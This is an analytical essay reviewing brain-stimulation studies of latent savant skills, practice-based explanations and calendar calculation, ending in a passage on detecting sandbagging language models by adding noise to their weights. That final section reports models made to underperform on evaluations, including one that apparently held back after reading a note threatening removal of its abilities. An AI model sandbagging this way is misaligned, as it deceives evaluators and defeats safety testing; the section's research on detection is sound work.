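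Jarrett also gives scores for two participants. Before the pulses, one never came within five dots of the right answer in 20 attempts, and afterwards she did so six times. The other improved from three times to ten. These are large gains, but someone picking random numbers between 50 and 150 would come within five dots about twice in 20 attempts. The participant who scored zero was therefore probably either unlucky or in the habit of guessing too low or too high. If her estimates all shifted in the right direction after the pulses, her score would rise without her seeing the individual dots any more clearly. The researchers could check this by comparing the spread of her guesses with their average error.

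These results also fall far short of the skill Snyder hoped to imitate, though getting 10 of 20 estimates within five dots is good for an untrained person. Snyder was inspired by the neurologist Oliver Sacks's report of autistic twins who saw a box of matches spill on the floor and both said "111", the exact number.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the dot experiment. The experiment had only 12 participants. In a group that small, one or two unusual people can change the result, and the study tends to reach significance only when luck has exaggerated the effect. A replication with 60 or 100 people could settle whether the effect exists, and it would be cheap for a laboratory that already has the equipment.

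### False memories and the wrong electrode

People with semantic dementia are less prone than others to "remember" the word "bread" after studying a list of related words, such as "loaf" and "sandwich", that doesn't include it. Snyder's group tried to give healthy people the same advantage by suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe. In an experiment led by Jason Gallate and published in 2009, 14 people studied word lists, received real or sham rTMS, and then took a memory test. They had 36% fewer false memories after real rTMS than after sham, and remembered just as many of the words they had seen.

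Snyder and Gallate then joined a team that tried the same task with tDCS. In *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase*, Boggio, Fregni and colleagues (2009) gave 30 students 27 words to learn on three themes. The test mixed nine of those words with nine new words that fitted the themes and nine unrelated words. The students received current while learning the words and while taking the test.

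The reduction in false memories was even larger, but it occurred with the anode on the left. An anode is supposed to make the cortex beneath it *more* excitable, which is the opposite of what Snyder's theory requires. The results of the two experiments, together with a pilot study that Boggio and colleagues mention, were as follows:

| Stimulation | Expected effect on the left anterior temporal lobe | False memories compared with sham |
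|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency rTMS on the left | Less active | 36% fewer |
| tDCS, anode left and cathode right | More excitable | 73% fewer |
| tDCS, anode left and a large, diffuse cathode right | More excitable | 46% fewer |
| tDCS, cathode left and anode right (pilot) | Less excitable | No difference |

The arrangement that Snyder would have predicted to work was the one that failed. Boggio and colleagues acknowledge that the results look contradictory, and suggest that the anode raised activity across a wide area, which then competed with the concept networks and made them less efficient. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results and had no brain scans to test it. If suppressing the concept area and exciting it both count as ways to weaken concepts, hardly any result of this kind could count against the theory.

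Stimulation could also reduce false memories by making people say "yes" less often. Better memory for the actual words should make people more confident about the words they saw, as well as less likely to "recognise" words they didn't see. During the stimulation, students in the group with the 73% reduction recognised 7.6 of the nine words they had seen, compared with 8.3 in the sham group. The difference was not statistically significant and had nearly vanished by the second test. But with scores so close to the maximum of nine, the test had little room to show whether the students had become more cautious in general.

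### Matchsticks

Snyder's group next turned to puzzles that people solve by dropping a wrong assumption. In *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, Chi and Snyder gave people false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and asked them to correct each sum by moving one stick. They had in mind Reverberi's patients, whose frontal damage had seemed to help with puzzles of this kind.

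The 60 participants first solved 27 problems by the same trick, turning an X into a V, to fix the trick in their minds. They then received one of three treatments and had six minutes to solve a problem that needed a quite different move, such as turning a plus sign into an equals sign.

With the cathode on the left and the anode on the right, 12 of 20 people solved the hardest problem, compared with four of 20 who received sham stimulation. The published counts imply that five of 20 solved it with the electrodes reversed. On an easier problem, 85% succeeded with the cathode on the left and 45% with sham stimulation.

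The reversed electrodes are the best control in any of these experiments. They should feel the same as the effective arrangement, so itching or expectation can hardly explain why one group did better. Each person also had only one kind of session, so they couldn't compare it with another. Chi and Snyder kept the current at 1.6 milliamperes because they had noticed that some people felt more tingling above that level. They don't describe any precautions to keep the experimenters from knowing which arrangement each person received.

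Chi and Snyder had not expected the success rate to triple. The estimate is very rough because each person contributed only one success or failure on the main problem, and the true advantage over sham could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 68 percentage points. In National Geographic's *Can electrical jolts to the brain produce eureka moments*, Arne Dietrich, a neuroscientist who studies creativity, called the technique "messy, to say the least". Snyder's account of weakened concepts ought to predict that the same electrode arrangement would help with both the puzzle and false memories, but the arrangement that helped with the puzzle was the reverse of the one that helped with false memories.

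A larger experiment found no clear benefit. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, tested 66 people on two days, once with real tDCS and once with sham. Each session included 19 matchstick problems and 20 word puzzles, which gave the researchers far more data from each person. One electrode arrangement had the anode over the right temporal lobe and the cathode over the left, as in Chi and Snyder's work. The other had the cathode on the left cheek instead, to stimulate only the right side of the brain.

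Neither arrangement significantly affected performance on either kind of puzzle. Aihara and colleagues consider the matchstick result inconclusive because the test lacked statistical power, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. But it suggests that a tripling of success is probably not typical of such problems.

### The nine dots

The best-known claim concerns a puzzle in which people must connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The solution requires lines that run past the edge of the square, which most people never think of drawing. Chi and Snyder (2012), in *Brain stimulation enables the solution of an inherently difficult problem*, reported that 14 of 33 people solved it with ten minutes of tDCS, again with the cathode on the left. Nobody solved it before the stimulation or with sham stimulation.

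The controlled comparison was much smaller than the figure of 33 suggests. The Creativity Post's *Brain Stimulation Makes the 'Impossible Problem' Solvable* reports that none of 22 people solved the puzzle before stimulation. Half then received real current and half received sham stimulation. Five of the 11 who received real current solved the puzzle, compared with none of the 11 in the sham group. A difference that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% counting differences in either direction. The other nine people who solved it were outside this comparison and had no matching sham group.

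Chi and Snyder did not give people a second task that required similar effort but didn't require them to abandon a fixed assumption. Such a task might have shown whether the current helped by making people more alert. Their explanation, that the stimulation stopped people from imposing an imaginary square on the dots, is only one of several that fit the results.

A direct replication appeared 14 years later, in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem* (Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues, 2026). The researchers knew of no earlier published attempt to repeat the work on the same part of the brain. They ran two studies and followed the original procedure especially closely in the second.

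| Experiment | Solved with real current | Solved with sham |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and Snyder, controlled comparison | 5 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Aycicegi-Dinn and colleagues, first study | 1 of 24 | 1 of 26 |
| Aycicegi-Dinn and colleagues, second study | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

Across the two replications, the success rate was 8% in both conditions (3 of 37 with real current and 3 of 39 with sham). If the true rate with real current were 14 in 33, the chance of three or fewer successes among 37 people would be less than one in 100,000. At that rate, two or fewer successes among the 13 people in the second study alone would happen only about 4% of the time. The combined results are compatible with a benefit of perhaps 12 or 13 percentage points, but not one of 42.

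Three people in the sham groups solved the puzzle without help. This undermines the premise that healthy people have practically no chance of solving it, which made a handful of successes after stimulation look extraordinary. If about one in 13 people can solve it, a handful is less remarkable, and the size of the sham group matters a great deal. At that rate, a group of 11 would contain no solvers about 41% of the time.

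Aycicegi-Dinn and colleagues also tested visuospatial skill before and after the session, and the real current did not improve those scores either. Based on Snyder's theory, one would expect some gain on tasks that depend on seeing shapes as they are. But the theory does not make a definite prediction for every such test, so these scores are weaker evidence against it than the puzzle results.

### The positive study with word puzzles

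In 2020, a team at Northwestern University had more success with high-definition tDCS, which surrounds one small electrode with a ring of four others to keep most of the current within a smaller area. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to three groups and analysed the results of 109. One group received current over the right anterior temporal lobe, another received sham stimulation, and the third received current over an area at the front of the left frontal lobe.

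Participants tried 120 word puzzles, 40 before stimulation, 40 during it and 40 afterwards. Each puzzle showed three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for one word that goes with all of them ("apple"). Participants had 15 seconds for each one. The group with right temporal stimulation solved 43.2% of the puzzles overall, compared with 36.4% for the sham group and 39.1% for the left frontal group. The right temporal group also did better than it had before stimulation.

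This study was better designed than most of the Sydney experiments. It had about 36 people in each group, many problems per person, real stimulation of a second brain site for comparison, and an experimenter who recorded the answers without knowing who was receiving current. It is reasonable evidence that stimulating the right anterior temporal lobe can help people solve these puzzles. However, another laboratory still needs to repeat it, and the gap between the two groups that received real current was only about four points.

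It gives little support to the latent-capacity hypothesis, however. The researchers tried to excite the right temporal lobe but did not try to suppress the left. The puzzles also depend on knowledge of meaning, whose influence Snyder wants to reduce. To get from "pine", "crab" and "sauce" to "apple", a person has to know what the words mean and which words they combine with, rather than attend to the shapes of the letters, so patients with semantic dementia would presumably do very badly.

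Solving such puzzles would not be a savant skill either. The difference between the right temporal and sham groups amounts to solving about 52 puzzles instead of 44, a modest gain in an ordinary ability that nearly all the participants already had to some extent. The matchstick and nine-dot puzzles are a little closer to Snyder's idea, because a familiar way of seeing them makes them harder to solve, but each still takes only a single good idea.

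### Can a single session of tDCS be relied on at all?

Many other claims about tDCS have run into the same difficulty. Learmonth, Felisatti and colleagues (2017), in *No Interaction between tDCS Current Strength and Baseline Performance*, tried to repeat a finding from their laboratory in Glasgow. In the earlier study, 38 people judged which side of a line was shorter, and a current through the parietal lobes shifted their judgements slightly to the right. People who were good at the task to begin with seemed to respond to a weak current, and those who were poor at it to a strong one.

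In the new study, each of 29 people received both strengths of current and a sham on different days. Stimulation had no effect, and the link with initial ability disappeared. That link had been appealing because it could explain why tDCS works in some studies and not in others. If stimulation helps only certain people at certain strengths, an average across everyone may hide a real effect. The idea could still be true, but the same researchers found no support for it when they tested it again.

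Learmonth and colleagues also summarise a series of meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. These found no reliable benefit from a single session of tDCS in healthy adults in any area of thinking they examined. Journals probably publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which would make tDCS look more effective than it is. Other researchers have disputed the meta-analyses, and pooling very different experiments could hide benefits on a few tasks. A new claim of a large benefit from one session still needs stronger evidence than it would if such benefits were common.

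Sham stimulation may not deceive people as well as researchers hope. At the end of the Glasgow experiment, participants guessed which of their three sessions had been the fake. Thirteen of 29 were right, as were 19 of 38 in the earlier study. Random guessing would give about 22 correct answers from those 67 people. They gave 32, and luck would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time, so evidently some people can tell. This should be less of a problem when each person has only one kind of session, as in Chi and Snyder's matchstick study.

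Uncertainty about what the current does in the brain is a particular problem for Snyder's hypothesis. Learmonth and colleagues write that the anode and cathode probably do not produce consistent excitation and inhibition. The outcome also depends on the strength and duration of the current, the task, and the state of the person's brain. A researcher who places the cathode over the left anterior temporal lobe therefore cannot assume that it has suppressed that region. Even a reliable improvement would not show that suppression caused it unless the researcher also measured activity there.

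These doubts about tDCS apply only partly to rTMS, which is stronger and acts on a smaller area. The failed nine-dot replication is not evidence against the dot-estimation result, which came from magnetic pulses and a different task, but no one has independently checked that result in 20 years. Snyder rightly cautioned that many factors could frustrate attempts to induce savant skills. But researchers who use those factors to explain every failure should say in advance which coil position, strength and type of person should produce a success.

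### What the effects would mean if they were real

If a large, well-blinded study confirmed that rTMS changes how people draw, it would show that the stimulated region influences drawing, which is not very surprising for a region that handles concepts. The drawings would support the latent-capacity hypothesis only if they also improved in the way Snyder predicts, with more accurate angles and proportions. Judges who did not know which session each drawing came from could assess this. Having participants draw a real horse in front of them would also help, because drawing from memory relies partly on their concept of a horse.

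Reducing false memories would be useful in practice, and Boggio and colleagues mention eyewitness testimony as a possible use of the earlier rTMS result. But a person who no longer thinks she saw "bread" has avoided an error without remembering more of the actual words. The finding would support Snyder's more modest claim that concepts distort what people report, but it would not indicate that anyone has an unusual latent memory ability.

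A confirmed improvement in estimating dots would support Snyder's hypothesis more strongly. If people became more accurate within 15 minutes, without feedback or practice, the visual information they needed must already have been in their brains, unused. Proofreading could provide similar evidence, since the eye takes in both copies of a repeated "the". An effect in ten of 12 people also comes much closer to supporting a claim about everyone than an effect in four of 11 or five of 17.

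None of these results would demonstrate a masked skill. No participant in Sydney showed a fully formed ability like Amato's piano playing or Serrell's calendar calculation, and Young's improved calendar calculators may have worked out part of the rule as they went along. The experiments also didn't test readiness to learn, because nobody practised for longer than a test session. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of beginners the same drawing lessons for a month, with real stimulation before each lesson for one group and sham stimulation for the other, and comparing how fast they learned.

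## Could compulsion and practice explain the new skills?

The stimulation sessions lasted minutes, but most people with acquired savant skills had months or years to practise, and many had a strong new urge to do so. Perhaps the injury changed only what they wanted to do, and they became good at it through ordinary practice.

A patient who can't stop painting, and does it for six hours a day, accumulates 2,190 hours in a year. A hobbyist who paints for two hours a week would take about 21 years to do the same. Someone who sees the patient's pictures after that first year will notice the talent but may not consider how much practice came before it.

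### How an urge could become a skill

A simple formula separates this explanation from its rivals:

skill = S + r × h

S is what a person can do on the first day, r is the gain from each hour of practice, and h is the number of hours. An injury that unmasked a complete skill would raise S, and one that made a person readier to learn would raise r. On the practice view, the injury raises only h. (Real learning slows down as people improve, so the formula exaggerates the benefit of the later hours.)

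If the practice view is right, a patient's first pictures should look like any beginner's. The patient should then improve as much per hour of practice as a healthy beginner, and should hardly improve at tasks they have not practised. Snyder's theory predicts better drawing as soon as the inhibition fails. It also predicts gains on tasks the person has never tried, such as spotting misprints or estimating the number of dots, because these tasks use the same visual detail.

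Miller's businessman and de Souza's retired secretary both improved over several years, as the practice view predicts. But nobody recorded how many hours they practiced, so their rate of learning is unknown. The practice view also fits the UCSF finding that patients who had taken up art copied a figure about as well as patients who had not, though the copying test was crude.

There is better evidence that brain disease can create the urge. In *The Neuropsychology of Visual Art*, the neurologist Anjan Chatterjee (2006) argues that patients with frontotemporal dementia start making art because their personality changes and they express obsessive traits by drawing. He finds the same pattern in other conditions. At 31, Franco Magnani had a fever that was probably encephalitis. He then painted hundreds of realistic scenes of Pontito, the Italian town where he grew up, and painted nothing else.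 McHugh began with hundreds of sketches, mostly of faces, and kept to a few themes even when covering whole rooms. A person who repeats a few subjects hundreds of times will probably get better at them, which could explain why such talents are often narrow.

Parkinson's disease provides evidence that does not depend on an accident. Patients have too little dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and doctors treat them with drugs that act on the dopamine system. Some patients then gamble, shop, eat or make art compulsively. The neuropsychologist Dahlia Zaidel describes several cases in *Creativity, brain, and art*, including four established writers and painters whose output became compulsive once treatment began. In her assessment, they produced more without becoming more talented or creative. We would expect this if the drugs raised h in people who already had most of the skill that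 practice could give them.

Another of Zaidel's cases is harder to explain by practice. A patient who had never written poetry began to write high-quality poems within a month of starting the drug, and eventually won an important prize. Zaidel thinks the treatment released a latent talent, and she notes that the patient's grandfather was an accomplished poet. He won the prize after a long period of steady writing, so practice may have contributed to it. But practice can hardly explain good poems in the first month, although a new poet, after a lifetime of reading and talking, starts with far more relevant experience than a new pianist.

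### Are congenital savants unusually obsessive?

In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), James Hughes and colleagues tested the link between obsession and skill. They gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported savant skills, 36 autistic adults who did not, and 31 adults with neither autism nor a savant skill. Because autism itself often involves obsessive interests, they needed to compare the two autistic groups to separate the effect of savant skill from that of autism.

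The obsession questionnaire covered four areas: contamination, repeated doubts, checking, and a mixture of worries and getting things "just right". The savants scored higher than the other autistic adults only on the last area, which includes questions about taking a long time to dress, bumping into people and believing in unlucky numbers. Seven of the 44 savants (16%) and two of the 36 others (6%) scored high enough to suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

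These results give the practice view modest support. An artist who has to get every detail right will probably spend longer on a drawing, but none of the questionnaires measured hours of practice. The participants reported their own savant skills, and the researchers did not check them. The savants also reported greater sensitivity to sounds, lights and other sensations, more interest in how systems work, and stronger technical and spatial abilities. Any of these could raise r, and some could raise S.

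The findings gave less support to two rival ideas. One is that savants have time to practise because they take less interest in other people, but the savants' social and communication scores did not differ from those of the other autistic adults. The other, which is close to Snyder's view, is that savants focus more on parts than on wholes, but the savants did not report a stronger preference for parts than the other autistic group. Hughes and colleagues note, however, that another team found such a difference with a more engaging task, so a questionnaire may be a poor way to detect it.

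### Can ordinary people learn calendar calculation?

In a second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 58 adults, including 13 autistic savants who did not already have this skill. The online training lasted about 35 minutes and covered three rules and only one year, 2015. Participants had two minutes to memorise each rule without writing anything down, and at the end they named the weekdays of 40 dates.

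| Group | People | Average score | Time per answer, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic savants | 13 | 74% | 17.8 seconds |
| Other autistic adults | 10 | 58% | 12.1 seconds |
| Neither autism nor savant skill | 35 | 77% | 12.1 seconds |

Guessing would give a score of about 14%. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, but the savants were clearly slower. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, as people who want to get things just right might. The savants may instead have found the task harder, although they had been as fast as the others at ordinary addition.

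The scores slightly overstate how well people did. The researchers left out nine people who had not engaged with the task, six of whom had scored below chance. Half the questions also had the same answer as the question before, and on the other half the average score across the groups was 65%. The result is still impressive for half an hour's training.

The method is easy to follow. Suppose that someone remembers that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday and wants to know the weekday of 17 December 2015:

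1. March, April and May have 92 days between them, which is 13 weeks and one day. So 1 June was a Monday.
2. June, July and August also have 92 days, so 1 September was a Tuesday.
3. September, October and November have 91 days, exactly 13 weeks, so 1 December was a Tuesday too.
4. The 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month always share a weekday. So 15 December was a Tuesday, and 17 December was a Thursday.

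One more rule extends the method to other years. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, and by one more whenever a 29 February falls in between. From 17 December 1990 to the same date in 2015 there are 25 years and six leap days, which move the weekday forward by 31 days, or four weeks and three days. The 2015 date was a Thursday, and counting back three days gives Monday, the correct weekday for 1990.

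The date ranges of some calendar savants are also less mysterious than they look. *Savant Calendrical Knowledge* (Reidy, 2012) mentions reports of savants who can cover up to 40,000 years. But there are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year. These calendars repeat in the same order every 400 years. Each year moves the weekday of a date forward by one day, and each of the 97 leap days moves it one more, for a total of 497 days, or exactly 71 weeks. A range of 40,000 years is therefore the same 400 years repeated 100 times.

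Speed is harder to acquire, but people without savant syndrome can acquire it. Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor tested a Princeton mathematics professor who had invented his own method as a teenager. According to Budge, in *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, he was faster than five of six savants on twentieth-century dates and beat all of them on dates from 2079 to 2099. He also matched the best of them on dates as late as the year 820,000, which has the same calendar as 2000. But he struggled to name years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, while the abler savants could list many in order. These savants may organise the calendar differently in memory, or have spent more time looking at whole years.

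A professor of mathematics is not typical, and Cowan is not convinced that practice is enough. He points out that the skill often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight, in untaught children. He also followed two boys, aged five and six, who deliberately learned calendars. They had found regularities that let them work out more distant years, but they covered fewer than ten years and took more than ten seconds to answer. They were evidently still learning, and both were exceptionally good at arithmetic.

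A savant's own explanation may not reveal how a skill developed. *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants* (1969) describes George, who would say only that his mother had taught him. His family recalled that at six he spent hours with an almanac containing a perpetual calendar, and later with a silver one that his father bought him. The researchers gave him a list of the dates of Easter. After a week he did better, and after two weeks he could give some correct dates between 1910 and 2000, though he still made mistakes. If George had simply been reading off hidden information, he should not have needed the list.

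### Why a change of style is not a gain in skill

Practice can build a skill after an injury only if the person can still see, move and learn. Zaidel's work on professional artists suggests that injured people often can. *Braque and Kokoschka* (Zaidel, 2017) describes two famous painters who suffered head wounds in 1915. Shrapnel hit Georges Braque, apparently on the left side, and he was in a coma for two days. When he returned to painting, he continued with Cubism. A bullet passed through Oskar Kokoschka's skull, probably on the right side, but he painted in hospital and remained an Expressionist. In Zaidel's view, neither man's skill declined or improved.

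She concludes that the ability to make art is spread widely through the brain. If so, it is unlikely to have a single off switch that an injury could release. Snyder can answer that his theory needs a switch only for access to detail, not for art as a whole. The two cases are also weak evidence about the brain, because no detailed medical records of the wounds exist. Zaidel infers the position of Braque's injury from a photograph of his bandage. (She says he stopped painting for nearly a year, but the dates she gives, May 1915 and around the summer of 1917, suggest about two.)

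Other artists' work did change after brain damage. A stroke on the right side of the brain made the German painter Lovis Corinth less aware of things on his left. He sometimes omitted details on that side of his portraits, and contours dissolved into the background. One critic thought the stroke had turned a great painter into a great artist. Katherine Sherwood had a stroke on the left side of the brain, lost strength in her right hand and taught herself to paint with the other. She had made intricate images before the stroke, but now painted with large, irregular circular movements, and her career flourished.

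Neither artist had gained an ability. Zaidel points out that a weaker hand changes the pressure of the brush and the curve of a line, and that people who have never painted also fail to notice one side of space after similar damage. Critics may reasonably prefer the new work, but their preference does not show that the artist can now do something they could not do before.

In *Artistic Production Following Brain Damage*, Chatterjee, Bromberger and colleagues (2011) tried to measure such changes by applying a standard scale for the features of pictures to the work of three artists, two with damage on the left side of the brain and one with damage on the right. All three artists' work became more abstract, more distorted and less realistic. Snyder's theory would predict more literal drawing after damage on the left, at least if it affected the anterior temporal lobe. But the direction of change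 is not consistent, because Chatterjee also describes a Swiss landscape painter whose work became more realistic after a small stroke deep in the left hemisphere.

An artist's style can also change suddenly. *When art is faced with brain surgery* (Duffau, 2024) describes this in a 36-year-old professional painter after surgeons removed a tumour from her right frontal lobe. Her ability to paint was already known, but if someone with no record as an artist had produced striking pictures after such an operation, people might have called it a new talent.

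### How losing concepts changes a picture

Chatterjee's patients with agnosia, an inability to recognise objects, help to explain how dementia might alter art without improving it. One artist could no longer assemble what he saw into whole objects but still knew what things were for. Asked to draw a telephone, he reasoned that it needed a base, a place to speak into and something to hear with, but he drew it poorly. Two other artists had instead lost much of their knowledge of what objects are, probably because of semantic dementia. When they had to draw an object from its name, without a model, they produced crude pictures like a young child's, yet one of them could copy a Botticelli portrait beautifully.

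So an artist can copy well without concepts, as Snyder would expect. But these two were artists before they fell ill, and Chatterjee does not claim that they copied better than before. Their new drawings may have looked more literal because only the literal part of their skill survived.

A Polish painter's work shows this more clearly. Before his stroke he painted antiwar pictures full of numbers, letters and other symbols. Afterwards he could hardly speak and no longer used symbols in his art, but he still painted realistic landscapes and portraits well. The stroke had taken away the symbolic part of his repertoire, though someone who saw only the pictures might have thought it had given him a new eye for detail.

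Some of the UCSF patients made art showing odd faces and unidentifiable animals. Viewers may find these works original or beautiful, but the patients may not have needed any new skill to make them.

### What practice does not easily explain

Amato's first week remains the hardest evidence for the practice view to explain. He told Fitzgerald that when the clerk in the music shop asked how long he had been playing, he answered, "About the last eight hours of my life." Eight hours of practice (h = 8 in the formula) cannot turn a beginner into an accomplished pianist at any normal rate of learning. Either he started with more skill than he realised, perhaps from the guitar and drums, or the music was simpler than it sounded to his mother, or the injury gave him something that practice had not. A recording from that week would make it much easier to choose between these explanations.

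The skill of Nadia, an autistic girl, is also hard to explain by practice alone, because she was drawing lifelike horses by the age of three. Chatterjee writes that she never went through the usual stage of simple, schematic figures, and that her skill changed little over time. She drew hundreds of horses, always copying from pictures, but other small children also draw constantly without getting such results. Chatterjee suggests that she was obsessed with horses and also lacked concepts that would interfere with what she saw. Her drawings became more ordinary as she learned to speak, which fits Snyder's theory better than it fits practice alone, although her interests may also have changed once she could talk.

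Snyder claims that practice does not improve the core skill, but the experts he cites in support allow that a savant may express it better over time. That qualification makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can always say that only the expression improved. This defence is weaker for calendar calculation, since George either knew the date of Easter in a given year or didn't. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that calendar savants name a weekday faster if the previous question concerned a month with the same pattern. The savants evidently use rules, whether or not they can state them.

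People often learn rules they can't explain, such as the grammar of their first language. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that autistic savants grasp the laws of the calendar implicitly after seeing only a limited number of calendars. That would still be learning, though remarkably fast. Pring and Hermelin (2002), in *Numbers and Letters*, found further evidence of such learning in an autistic calendar calculator who quickly mastered rules linking letters and numbers that he had never practised. Practice on calendars should not have helped him much with these, so he probably had a high rate of learning for rules of this kind.

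Compulsion and long hours are clearly not enough on their own, since few of the many people with compulsions become savants. Zaidel writes that people who take up art after brain damage often produce so much that they ought to experiment and improve, yet she sees no creativity in the published examples. Chatterjee has treated artists with dementia who spend hours in the studio "puttering around" and finish very little.

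Defenders of the practice view can reply that the compulsion must be for an activity that practice improves. Gamblers don't become more skilful by spending more time at a slot machine. The person must also notice mistakes and try to correct them, which a patient who makes the same picture every day may not do. This reply is sensible, but it means that compulsion explains only part of the result. People also differ in how much they improve with each hour of practice. A patient who improves very little will produce many poor drawings, and neurologists will not publish the case.

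Zaidel gives more weight to inborn talent, and argues that no amount of disinhibition would help someone who lacked it. She takes the small number of dementia patients who become artists as a sign that those few had a dormant talent. This contradicts Snyder's claim that everyone has the latent capacity, as does a similar suggestion from Friedberg's team.

### Could release and practice both be true?

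Miller, whose dementia patients inspired much of the debate, told Fitzgerald that obsessive practice may account for some of their new skills, but that changes in the brain's connections also contribute.

One possibility is that brain damage releases only an interest, and practice supplies the skill. This would explain why so many patients report a sudden urge and a gradual improvement, and it relies only on what neurologists already know about compulsive behaviour. But it would leave little of the latent-capacity hypothesis, because it would show only that many adults could learn to paint if they badly wanted to.

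In the other, damage also gives the person better access to visual detail, so they learn more from each hour of drawing. Both r and h would rise, and because the formula multiplies them, doubling each would quadruple the gain. Part of Snyder's theory would then still hold as an explanation of faster learning, at least for drawing from observation.

A combined theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute every sudden change to release and every gradual one to practice. To test it, researchers would have to record hours of practice and measure skill from the start, which they can rarely do after an accident. This would be easier with Parkinson's disease, because doctors know in advance when a patient will start taking dopamine drugs. Researchers could collect drawings from every new patient before the first dose, ask the few who develop an urge to draw to log their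 hours, and give healthy beginners the same amount of practice. If a doctor later reduced the dose and the urge faded, a skill gained through practice should remain.

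## Does disturbing an AI model's internals reveal abilities that testing missed?

A language model does not practise between two tests unless someone trains it. If a disturbance raises its score without any training, the hours of practice (h) in the formula skill = S + r × h are zero, so practice cannot explain the gain, as it might in most human cases. Researchers can also copy a model, disturb the copy and give both versions the same questions, which is impossible with a person who has had a head injury.

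Researchers can deliberately hide an ability in a model and then test whether a disturbance brings it back. This resembles Sprague's second operation on his cats, which restored sight that the first had taken away. In other experiments, a disturbance improves a model in which nobody has hidden an ability, which is closer to what the latent-capacity hypothesis claims about people.

### Weights and noise

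A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4. A large model has billions of weights, and training consists of adjusting them until the model predicts text well. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, but it is spread across so many of them that researchers can rarely locate a particular fact.

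Researchers disturb the model by adding a small random number to each weight. They draw these numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation, σ, sets their typical size. If the two weights above become 0.51 and −0.19, the sum changes from 0.4 to 0.45. This kind of change is called a perturbation, and it contains no instruction about the task. A little noise usually has almost no effect on the model's answers, but a lot of it turns them into nonsense.

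### Noise and deliberate underperformance

Companies and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, and a model that scored low on purpose could pass as harmless. This strategic underperformance is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model causes it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed detecting it by adding noise to the model. They reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. But in a sandbagging model, noise might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability.

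The researchers made models underperform in three ways. Most models received a prompt telling them to get many answers wrong. Two were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The last, Mistral Large, received no instruction to do badly, only a note that gave it a reason to.

For each model and test, Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and scored the model at each step. They did this five times with different random numbers and calculated the improvement ratio:

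improvement ratio = best score with noise / original score

A model whose score rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. Across all the comparisons, ordinary models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and models made to underperform had ratios between 1.18 and 10.29. The table shows some of these comparisons. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, AI2 is a multiple-choice test on school science, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test on hazardous knowledge.

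| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Mistral 7B | AI2 | Prompt | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3 medium | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
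| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Developers' note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier that used only the ratio told the two kinds of model apart about 96% of the time, even for models left out of its training. Tice and colleagues concluded that the method is reliable and works on any model.

The Mistral Large result matters most for safety because the model was told to do its best, not to fail. But it also saw a note, supposedly from a developers' meeting, saying that the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5% on the subject. The model solved about two-thirds of 30 problems without noise and all 30 with noise. In the control condition, where the note said the model would get more training if it scored below 95%, noise made little difference.

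It is less clear that the model was following a strategy. A score of 67% is far too high to avoid the penalty in the note, although each problem came in a separate conversation, so the model may have held back in only some of them. The effect also disappeared when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase reminding the model that someone was monitoring its answers, and the test was too expensive to repeat often enough to estimate the error. Still, nobody gets 30 arithmetic problems right by guessing, so the model could clearly solve the ones it had missed.

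### What the improvement ratio hides

On multiple-choice tests, however, noise can raise a model's score without revealing any hidden ability. Random guessing among four options gets about 25% right. Suppose a model deliberately scores 5%, and noise destroys both its knowledge and its ability to follow the instruction to fail. It then guesses, and its score rises to 25%, an improvement ratio of 5.

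The highest ratio in the study, 10.29 for Phi-3 medium, could have arisen this way. No score can exceed 100%, so the original score must have been below 9.8%, well under chance. If it was 2.4%, guessing alone would produce the published ratio. If it was 7%, the same ratio would mean that the noised model scored 72% and had recovered a great deal of knowledge.

A score that far below chance is suspicious even without added noise. On a test with 100 four-choice questions, someone who guesses would get nine or fewer right less than one time in 20,000. To score that low, a model has to use information about which answers are correct to avoid them. The prompt told the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority of the questions wrong, so an evaluator could have detected the deliberate failure using only the answer key.

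A better measure would count only what the model recovers above chance:

recovered share = (*m* − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

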